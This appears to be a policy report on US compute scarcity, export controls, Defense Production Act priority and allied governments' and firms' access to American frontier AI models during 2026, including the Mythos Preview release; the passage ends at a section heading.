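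Epoch estimates that total spending on AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US economic output. The big cloud companies have been increasing their spending by about 70% a year. Once frontier developers have used up the spare capacity described above, total spending would have to more than double each year for their compute to keep growing fourfold annually. Epoch thinks that is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

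### Why falling costs have not ended the shortage

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, which means it halves roughly every three months. If users kept asking for the same work, that decline would soon make up for any shortage of chips.

Customers buy much more AI as prices fall. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 12-fold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. If its prices had fallen as fast as Epoch's trend and its customers had wanted the same quality throughout, they would have been buying more than 150 times as much work as a year earlier. The true increase was smaller because many of them moved to newer models that cost more to run. In both cases, customers spent the savings on more or better AI, and the chips stayed in use.

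### Use by country

The location of chips is a poor guide to who uses them. OpenAI has around one billion users, most of whom live outside the US, and many of their requests go to American data centres.

Microsoft and Anthropic publish better evidence. Microsoft estimates what share of each country's working-age people use AI tools. Anthropic compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. In both companies' figures for 2025, Singapore ranked above the United States, even though Singapore has no frontier developer and hosts a tiny fraction of the world's chips.

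High use shows that people could get some model at a price they were willing to pay, but not that they had the newest one or a promise of continued supply. Singapore's high ranking would not protect it if the US government ordered developers to stop serving foreigners, and its heavy use would make the loss worse. Low use is just as ambiguous, because it can result from low incomes, an older population or poor model performance in the local language. Microsoft's measure also hides large differences in compute because it counts people, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

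### What equal use per person would take

No developer publishes its inference compute by country, so any estimate of what equal use would require must include guesses. The estimate below covers the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and the three developers with the most compute at the end of 2025.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (C) | 4.5 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's middle estimates, December 2025 |
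| Share used for inference (f) | 50% | Epoch's rough figure for OpenAI in 2025, applied to all three |
| American share of inference (s) | 40% | Guess |
| Allied share of inference (a) | 25% | Guess |
| US population (P_u) | 340 million | Rounded |
| Allied population (P_a) | 760 million | Rounded |

The extra compute needed to bring allied use per person up to the American level is

$$E = C f \left( s\,\frac{P_a}{P_u} - a \right) = 4.5 \times 0.5 \times \left( 0.4 \times \frac{760}{340} - 0.25 \right) \approx 1.45 \text{ million H100-equivalents}$$

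On these assumptions, Americans used about 2,700 H100-equivalents per million people and the allies about 740. To match the American rate, the allies would need 2 million in total, and they already had 0.56 million. The additional 1.45 million would draw about 1.6 gigawatts at OpenAI's ratio of power to compute.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the two guesses. It would be 0.7 million if Americans accounted for 30% of inference and allies for 35%, and 2.1 million if the shares were 50% and 20%.

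Without any new chips, dividing the same inference capacity equally among all 1.1 billion people would have cut American use per person by half, which no US government would accept. The gap looks smaller compared with new supply. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google. However, the estimate describes demand in December 2025. If inference has since quadrupled with the shares unchanged, the gap is now nearly 6 million H100-equivalents.

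Access parity would probably take less than this, because at American prices many allied users would still buy less than Americans do.

Of the figures taken from sources, the 50% for inference is the least certain. Gan's figure of at least 73% for uses other than serving paying customers would leave at most 27% for those customers. If 27% applied to all three developers, the gap would fall from 1.45 million to about 0.8 million, and the compute they could in principle move to customers would grow from 2.25 million to 3.3 million. Free users may explain part of the difference between 50% and 27%, because Epoch's figure includes them and Gan's does not.

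Even if developers published the split, an annual average would hide how much of their compute serves customers at the busiest hours.

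## Legal evidence: the US rules on foreign use of models

Even a developer with spare chips can serve allied customers only if US law allows it. The most important laws are export controls. They were designed for goods that cross a border, so they are awkward to apply to a model that stays in Virginia while a firm in Rotterdam uses it.

### From an act of Congress to a letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power to control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department exercises that power through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which publishes the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations list controlled items by code and specify the destinations and buyers for which exporters need a licence. When an exporter applies, officials decide under a stated policy, such as a presumption of denial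 or a case-by-case review. BIS can also create a licence exception, which lets exporters who meet certain conditions export without applying for a licence.

Under the US rules, "export" covers sending an item abroad and, for technology, releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States. Separate terms cover sending an item from one foreign country to another and transferring it within a country.

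BIS can also bind a single company without publishing a rule, by sending an "is-informed" letter that tells the company it now needs a licence for particular products or customers. BIS had already sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The June 2026 order to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter, and the first use of export controls against frontier models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required a licence for access to the models as well as for the models themselves.

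Such letters are in tension with the 2018 Act, which calls for export rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quotes this phrase. A letter is timely, but a customer in Rotterdam may learn of it only when the model stops working.

It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software on an American server, concluding that a company exported nothing if foreigners could use the software remotely but could not download it, and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Ordinary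 Claude customers have almost exactly this kind of access.

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of testing this argument in court. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue over its loss of access. Such cases are hard to win because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A plaintiff can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

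### A written tier for 18 allies

The United States came closest to writing a list of favoured allies into its AI rules in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It also introduced a control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). According to *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), that threshold was about ten times the computation used to train GPT-4 and similar models. The control did not apply to open weights.

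The framework then relaxed these requirements for some countries and tightened them for others:

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Closed weights above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies and partners | No cap | Exempt for approved companies |
| Middle | Most countries, including Poland, Portugal, Israel, India and Singapore | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with more for approved companies | Licence required |
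| Bottom | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia | Refusal by default | Refusal by default |

The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.

Suppose an American developer wanted to run an above-threshold model closer to its European customers. Once it had approval, it could have copied the weights to Frankfurt without a licence, but it would have needed one for Warsaw. A Polish firm could still have used the model from either Frankfurt or Virginia, because BIS did not treat remote use as an export. The framework therefore limited Poland much more as a host for data centres than as a customer.

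Even the top group of allies did not get equal access. BIS kept the licence requirement for every destination and made exceptions for the allies. It reasoned that thieves or smugglers might obtain a model even from a trustworthy recipient in an allied country with strong export controls. Some allied buyers had to certify that they would not transfer their chips outside the group or rent them over the cloud to anyone outside it. For shipments above roughly 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the chips were shipped, according to JD Supra.

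American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States to qualify for the broadest authorisation. This had little effect on allies at the time, since the United States already had more than half of the world's capacity. But it would have limited how far these companies could shift their compute towards allies, however much land and power the allies offered.

The framework covered where chips and weights could go, but not the service that most customers buy. It set no common release date, usage limit or price, and it did not oblige any developer to sell. Its one advantage for allies over the later letter to Anthropic was that BIS gave companies four months' notice before they had to comply.

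### What the middle group objected to

The top group excluded 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the EU's 27, which split the EU's single market. Poland and the Baltic states had particular reason to resent this, because they had strongly supported American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Harithas suspects that BIS applied a second, unofficial test of whether a country's export enforcement matched America's. If so, a loyal military ally could fail because its customs service was weak.

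The other complaint was about the cap. Malaysia had been on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026, and India had its own plans. The standard allowance of 49,901 H100-equivalents had to last for three years, and it equals about 4% of what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. Harithas adds that it would cover only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, though each of these does more work, so the cut is smaller than it sounds. The main problem was that the allowance stayed fixed while the leading developers' compute kept multiplying.

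Defenders of the framework replied that few of these countries were serious contenders in AI. Harithas answered that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it will probably not win. He also expected the framework to push the middle group towards open-weight models, which it did not restrict.

### What survived the end of the framework

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it later, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*. People usually call this the rescission, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed most of the text, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster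 lists no new tier for allies among the changes.

The older controls on China remained in force. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company receives them in Germany or Japan. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* reports that exports to most Gulf states also still needed licences, while exports to India, Malaysia and some other countries no longer did.

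The end of the framework changed little about the 18 allies' access to chips, and it left Poland better off. But the regulations no longer contain a compute threshold for closed models, and the government can still impose a licence requirement by letter. A developer deciding whether to promise a Japanese bank five years of service therefore cannot look up which future models will need a licence.

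### Government preview and "trusted partners"

The government also has a classified threshold. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs agencies to build a classified set of tests for models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models".

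A developer may offer the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The government also helps choose those partners. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

The order does not mention allies. It does not bar a Japanese bank from becoming a trusted partner, but it gives the bank no right to be considered. Its examples of who should get help with AI cyber defence are all domestic: federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

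The 30-day wait does not in itself make access unequal for ordinary customers, because a firm in Ohio has to wait as long as one in Rotterdam. Access can become unequal when officials choose the partners, or if allied evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute see a model weeks after their American counterparts.

Participation is formally voluntary for developers. The order states that its provisions on frontier models must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security argues that the administration would have had to rely on a statute to create such a system lawfully, and the order does not. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* contends that the voluntary review, the June export controls and government-approved releases together amount to licensing. HSF Kramer also warns that a company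 that stays out of the review risks sudden export controls.

This argument is persuasive, but the debate about presidential power tends to overlook its consequence for allies. Export control law lets the government stop a developer from serving foreigners but gives it no similar power to stop the developer from serving Americans at home. The legal threat behind the voluntary scheme therefore falls mainly on foreign users, even when the concern is about the model itself. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it can collect citizenship data, which may make the next order easier to apply to foreign users alone.

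The administration reportedly completed the detailed review framework in early August but had not published it by 13 October. On that date, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two accounts are not independent.

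In October the White House reversed its block on British testing, which suggests that it can make exceptions if the framework does bar foreign governments. An exception granted in private is useful to Britain but insecure, since officials could withdraw it just as privately. RUSI contrasts this secrecy with the EU's AI Act, whose articles 91 and 92 set out publicly when European officials may demand information or evaluate a model.

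### Licences for renting chips

The government has been more open about cloud computing. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. It also says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which suggests that BIS was not the main decision-maker.

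Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That many H100s have enough memory for about ten copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, at two bytes per weight, but are far too few to serve a national market.

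Linked data centres count together towards the limit, so operators cannot avoid it by spreading a customer over several sites. The duty also applies to chips after their first sale. A Swedish operator that bought chips for Swedish customers and later decided to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company would need an American licence for the change of use, even if it had bought the chips second-hand. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing future chip supplies.

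BIS has not declared that remote use is itself an export. According to Wiley, the rule narrows BIS's old position on the cloud without overturning it. This makes little practical difference to a data centre in Stockholm, because its right to keep receiving and using American chips now depends partly on who its customers are. The rule is aimed at China and may free some capacity for allied users, but BIS could use the same method against other customers by changing the list of countries.

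The rule also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which is a treaty ally, on the grounds that buyers there might divert them. Buyers with American headquarters or parents can qualify for an exemption. A Singaporean cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Singapore may be able to get without one. In under two years, US policy on Malaysia has gone from a planned cap to no licence requirement and back to a licence requirement. BIS published the rule three days after first showing it to the public, and is taking comments while it is already in force.

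### Permission without a right

Almost all these controls are about security, but a shortage at home can already affect an export licence. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case. To qualify, exporters must certify that supply in the United States is sufficient, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The condition applies to chips for China, not models for allies, but it shows that BIS is willing to make foreign sales depend on whether US supply is sufficient.

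As of December 2026, American developers generally need no licence to let allied customers use their commercial models, and for most models they have never needed one. BIS lifted the June controls after 18 days and has since deleted its published control on model weights.

None of the US rules described here entitles an allied government or company to continued service. The law firm Paul Weiss found no overarching federal rules on frontier models in mid-2026, only a mix of executive orders and export directives. The executive order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A licence exception lasts only until BIS changes it, and BIS can override a general permission with a letter. Woodward and Rogoyski add that allied customers had no contractual remedy when they lost access in June.

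Americans have no legal right to buy a frontier model either, but the government cannot use export law to block their access within the United States. Congress could give allies similar protection by exempting them from such letters.

That would still not oblige a developer to sell to them. A company short of chips can turn away a Dutch customer and keep an American one without breaking any export rule. The government could even require priority for domestic customers, through new legislation such as the proposed GAIN AI Act or existing powers under the Defense Production Act.

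## Policy documents: the case for and against serving domestic users first

Several American policy documents from 2025 and 2026 ask for chips or models to go to domestic users first. Most of them would take little from allied customers, because they concern secure government sites, scientific supercomputers or chips bound for China. But orders under the Defense Production Act could push an allied customer down the queue for a model it already uses.

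### Chips for the spy agencies

In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for US intelligence agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Congress still had to approve the money, so the administration moved $800 million from other budgets to get some capacity sooner. The agencies were short of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. Without those chips, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Anthropic's Mythos also works on older chips, and the White House let the NSA keep using it even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain threat.

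This shortage arose because the agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years for suitable data centres, not because of foreign customers. Their classified networks run in buildings that are physically separate from the public internet, and cloud companies cannot quickly convert a commercial data centre to classified work. If OpenAI had stopped serving all of Europe that month, the CIA would still have had nowhere secure to run the newest ChatGPT.

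OpenAI cited the news in a letter to congressional leaders a few days later. In it, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff under government control. Lehane gave the example of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model for security research because it already had a suitable supercomputer.

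Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency oil store, but recognises that the two differ. One difference that matters a lot for allies is that the government can store oil and add it to supply later, but nobody can store inference. Chips also lose value as newer ones come out. A compute reserve therefore has to be used every day, or the government pays for idle machines while other customers wait. The government could rent out spare time and take it back in an emergency, but not at classified sites, which are cut off from the internet.

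In the letter, Lehane does not say how much capacity the government needs. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells the models that would run on the chips. Lehane mentions supporting allies but does not propose giving them any of the capacity.

### First refusal on chips

The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers first refusal on some AI chips intended for export. Senator Jim Banks submitted it in September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2025). Before selling advanced chips to a covered country, a chipmaker would have had to publish the price and quantity, give Americans at least 15 business days to buy on the same terms, and serve them first. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, that the sale would not create one, and that it was not offering foreign buyers better terms. Officials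 would have had to refuse the export licence without this certification.

Senator Jim Banks called the GAIN AI Act "simply an American first amendment", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), but it would have given Americans the first chance to buy chips only over buyers in certain countries. These were countries under a US arms embargo and countries that host or plan to host an embargoed country's military or intelligence facilities. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* puts their number at about two dozen, including China. A Japanese or French company could have bought chips without Americans being offered them first.

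The bill might have helped allies. If Nvidia had a backlog of American orders, it could not have certified a sale to China, but it could still have sold the same chips to a German buyer. The precedent was a risk for allies, because Congress could later have changed one definition to give American buyers first refusal over sales to other countries as well.

The Senate passed the bill in October 2025 in its version of the defence legislation. According to Lawfare, Congress left it out of the final version after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, reports that by July 2026 the chip proposals heading for the next defence bill were the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts, all aimed at China. A January 2026 rule keeps part of the original bill's idea by requiring exporters of certain chips to China to certify that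 US supply is sufficient.

### Time on government supercomputers

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI and the Energy Department's supercomputers. That December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* (Sofi, 2026) reports that all 24 were American. The order gave American companies a detailed route to the supercomputers but offered foreign partners only collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

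Sofi's main concern is AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Australian and British researchers are developing quantum sensors and autonomous submarines that need very large computers, and Sofi argues that shutting them out makes each ally pay for its own computers. Britain, for example, plans a new supercomputer for 2027 with money that could have gone to the sensors.

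Japan became the Genesis Mission's first foreign partner in June 2026. According to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026), the two countries plan to invest $500 million each over five years, if their legislatures provide the money, and joint teams will use both American supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku. FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026) reports that researchers from each country can get the same permissions as the other country's researchers, and that officials expected to announce more allied partners later in the year.

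That is close to access parity, but only for the scientists in 11 joint teams. Japan also brought money and its own supercomputer, which a smaller ally might not be able to match.

### How a priority order works

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president put national defence orders ahead of all others. Congress has since widened "national defense" to include preparing for and recovering from natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*).

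A government agency uses the Act by putting a rating on a contract. Most military orders get the lower rating, DO. The supplier must schedule a DO order ahead of unrated orders if that is necessary to deliver on time, and an order with the higher rating, DX, ahead of both, according to *DPA Title I One Pager for Industry*, a guide from the defence trade association NDIA. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026) says the rating binds the supplier even if it has to break promises to existing customers.

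Suppose a Dutch bank has booked capacity on an American cloud for March, and the Energy Department then places a rated order for the same machines. The cloud company must serve the department first. An unrated customer in Ohio could also lose its booking, because the rated order takes priority regardless of the other customers' nationality. But if the company then gives Americans first claim on the remaining capacity, allies bear the whole loss, as in the earlier worked example.

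Such an order could cover access to a model as well as cloud capacity. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government could get priority over other customers for Anthropic's ordinary service. Rozenshtein considers this power well established because agencies regularly use it to buy software and IT services. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that a president could also use the Act to acquire chips for a public cloud.

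Using the Act to put all American businesses first would be much harder. A marketing firm in Ohio does no defence work, so an agency would struggle to justify a rated order on its behalf. The president would instead need the Act's separate power to allocate materials, services and facilities. The wording of that power is extremely broad, but Rozenshtein notes that presidents have barely used it since the Korean War and that courts distrust claims of vast power based on ambiguous laws. The Trump and Biden administrations did use the Act's broader powers during the pandemic to redirect vaccines, test kits and medical supplies, so a president might try the same with computing power in an emergency.

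Under the Defense Production Act, a company can normally reject a rated order for something it does not supply. The government therefore has a stronger legal case for demanding the existing Claude than a retrained version. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use, but that dispute was over terms of use, not scarce chips.

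The priority system can also help allies. The US can use it to provide military or critical-infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)*. In principle, officials could put a Polish grid operator ahead of American advertisers. The US already has security-of-supply arrangements with some allies for defence goods.

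Congress has to renew the Act regularly, and most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the administration turned to the Act again in October to increase fuel production. This suggests that at least some of the powers remain in force.

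### Which uses compete with allied demand

| American use | Computing power it needs | Effect on allied customers |
|---|---|---|
| Classified intelligence work | New chips in separate, secure buildings | Competes for new chips, but not for existing commercial capacity |
| Government work on unclassified networks | Commercial data centres | Competes directly |
| First refusal under the GAIN AI Act | Chips bound for China and similar countries | Takes nothing from most allies |
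| Genesis Mission | Energy Department supercomputers | Competes with allied scientists, but hardly with firms |
| Rated order for a commercial model | The developer's existing capacity | Displaces unrated customers of any nationality |
| Ordinary American firms and consumers | The developer's existing capacity | Competes directly, on by far the largest scale |

The spy agencies' $9 billion is less than Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 and less than 1% of this year's worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres. Even if the agencies spent all of it on chips that allied customers would otherwise have used, those customers would barely notice. The agencies will probably ask for more, and a war could suddenly increase military demand. But in peacetime, allies' main competitors for computing power are American businesses, and none of these documents proposes serving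 those businesses before allied users of the same models.

### The case for putting Americans first

Military need is the most persuasive reason for domestic priority. US forces also defend the allies, so in a war few allied governments would object if those forces got access to the chips first. Models improve within months while new data centres take years to build, and Lehane warns that defenders may still be preparing for one jump in capability when the next arrives. The US would therefore be sensible to reserve military capacity before a crisis, but military need would not justify putting American civilian users ahead of allied ones, such as an advertising agency ahead of a Danish hospital.

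Voters have a broader claim to be served first, because American communities supply the land and electricity for most of the data centres. Polls show that data centres are unpopular, and *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new ones. It finds that much of the opposition comes from worries about electricity prices and jobs. A family in Virginia might fairly ask why a data centre that raises its electricity bill is serving Germany while Virginian firms wait. The text of the GAIN AI Act included a similar complaint, that small businesses, start-ups and universities were waiting months for chips.

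This is the only one of these arguments that could justify domestic priority across the whole economy, so allies should take it seriously. However, the family's bill would be the same if the data centre served only Americans. Making the developer pay for new power lines and generators would help the family more directly, without turning German customers away.

The security arguments are narrower. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it indefinitely without its safeguards, which is a good reason to be careful about which foreign data centres hold the weights. But customers never receive the weights, so the risk of theft does little to justify denying allies access to a model hosted in the United States.

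A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by using the answers that ordinary customers receive. In this process, called distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed roughly equally well. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), published by the Washington defence think tank CNAS, says many people believe that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either through distillation or through informal conversations.

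Every new foreign customer is another possible route for someone to copy a model through distillation. But a copier can also open accounts through an American front company, so excluding allies would leave a large gap in protection. Identity checks and monitoring for suspicious patterns of questions would work on customers in every country.

Misuse is a stronger reason for delay, at least for models that can find and exploit software flaws, because defenders benefit from a head start. But this supports choosing early users by what they do, as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme does by selecting organisations with verified responsibilities for cyber defence. A Dutch grid operator could meet that criterion as easily as a Texan one, but choosing by nationality would make it wait behind Americans with no role in cyber defence.

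Finally, the US can use its control of computing power as a bargaining tool. CNAS argues that the country that leads in supplying compute worldwide will have great influence over the rules for its use. Washington might offer access in return for better security or stricter controls on exports to China. But this works only if allies expect to receive the access they bargain for. A rule that always served Americans first would leave US negotiators with much less to offer.

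### Less than the frontier for partners

CNAS proposes a middle course, in which the United States keeps control of the most capable computing infrastructure and provides "subfrontier" compute to partners worldwide. It wants frontier training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, and names Britain and Australia as trusted frontier partners. It also suggests giving other countries useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier-scale data centres.

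This would make infrastructure unequal, but not necessarily access to models. A data centre much too small to train a frontier model can still run many copies of one. A country limited to modest data centres could also use the newest models over the internet, as it could under the January 2025 framework.

The proposal would conflict with parity if "subfrontier" came to mean that partners should use only older models. CNAS does not say that, and it warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. It made the proposal in July 2025, before the US government had told any developer to withhold a model from foreigners, so it does not say what partners should get when there is not enough inference for everyone.

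### Lost customers and lost trust

Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's surveillance of internet traffic. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls that when President Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, he alarmed everyone else and led them to look for alternatives to American technology. Kerry thinks the June 2026 order to Anthropic did similar damage by treating allies like adversaries.

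The comparison is convincing on trust but less so on sales. The Snowden affair led to years of legal trouble, and the EU's highest court twice struck down agreements on transferring data to the US. Yet American companies still own most of the world's AI computing power. Kerry also notes that some 46 countries are publicly funding about 135 AI projects of their own. These projects show a strong wish for independence, but many presumably began before the June order, and a funded project may never produce a competitive model.

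David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, opposed restrictions on both chips and models. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that Sacks urged Republican senators to drop the bill in September 2025 and that the administration worried it would undermine a plan to flood world markets with American technology. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compares the bill to the Biden administration's unpopular chip caps. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that Sacks warned in June 2026 that limiting access to the best American models would depart from the strategy Trump had set out a year earlier.

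A plan to flood the world market with chips works only if there are enough chips. During a shortage, Nvidia, like an AI developer, loses little today by refusing a foreign order, though it may lose the customer in later years. Allies' interests only partly match Sacks's position. They gain if Washington stops restricting models, but they may lose if Nvidia sells China scarce chips that would otherwise have gone into data centres serving allies.

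Restrictions could also push allied users towards Chinese open-weight models, which American officials cannot switch off. Axios found that the use of Chinese models had surged on OpenRouter, where several were among the most popular, but it attributes the surge to customers trying to save money, which they would have done without any restrictions. A German company is likely to switch permanently only if it fears losing the American model and the Chinese one does the work it needs nearly as well.

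Leaving allies with weaker models could also make American networks less safe. Banks and power companies in different countries use much of the same software, so a Korean bank that finds and reports a flaw may help protect hospitals in Ohio. American firms also depend on foreign suppliers, and an attacker may be able to get in through the least secure one. The US therefore has a selfish reason to equip allied defenders, who should need little of its computing capacity.

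### What the US needs from its allies

The United States needs its allies' help to build the data centres that would end the shortage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that Japan, the Netherlands and the US make the most sophisticated chip-making equipment, and that Taiwan and South Korea have many of the advanced chip factories. The US also imports most of its large electrical transformers and waits more than two years for them on average. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against using the Defense Production Act to get power equipment ahead of other buyers, because officials could easily misjudge such a fast-moving industry.

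One proposal is a loose coalition of democracies that would share the work of building AI infrastructure. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, northern Europe a cool climate, and Norway and Japan money. Spreading the data centres over several countries might also calm American voters who feel they are carrying the whole burden. If Washington does not lead such a group, some allies may make arrangements with China or the Gulf states instead. France and the United Arab Emirates are already planning a joint data centre worth more than $30 billion.

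This is a good argument against treating allies as ordinary foreigners, but like the developers' need for foreign revenue, it matters more for planning new data centres than for this year's shortage. An administration that cares mainly about the next few months could cut allies off now and face the consequences later.

Allies could try to make the consequences more immediate by threatening to withhold equipment, but that would hurt them too. If the Netherlands stopped selling chip-making machines to factories that supply the US, it would damage its most valuable technology company and prolong the shortage that was keeping its own firms waiting. The threat is more useful while the two sides are negotiating an agreement than after the US has cut off access.

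## The observed record: allied access from April to December 2026

Several times between April and December 2026, allied users lost access to a frontier model or waited longer for one than Americans did. US officials reportedly cited scarce compute in only one of these cases, in April, when they wanted to protect their own agencies' use of Claude Mythos Preview. The other losses and delays came from security worries, politics and the developers' own choices, so more chips would probably not have prevented them.

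### The first 50 organisations

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. They included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). The think tank ORF Middle East noted in May that Anthropic had not publicly named any companies from outside the United States. Some of the roughly 40 unnamed organisations may have been foreign.

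Before the White House stepped in, Anthropic had restricted Mythos because it thought a model so good at exploiting software flaws was too dangerous to release widely. The worry was reasonable, since a small group in a private online forum accessed Mythos without permission on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

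British officials got access much sooner than most allied companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts had said by 19 April that they could use Mythos through the AI Security Institute, so they waited at most 12 days.

Other governments had to prepare for a model they could not examine. India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the central bank and others on 23 April, according to ORF Middle East. In Singapore, a minister told parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not expect early access to every frontier model. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access, while the Swiss financial regulator warned that uncontrolled, broad availability of such models would itself be a "systemic risk".

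### The White House's compute objection

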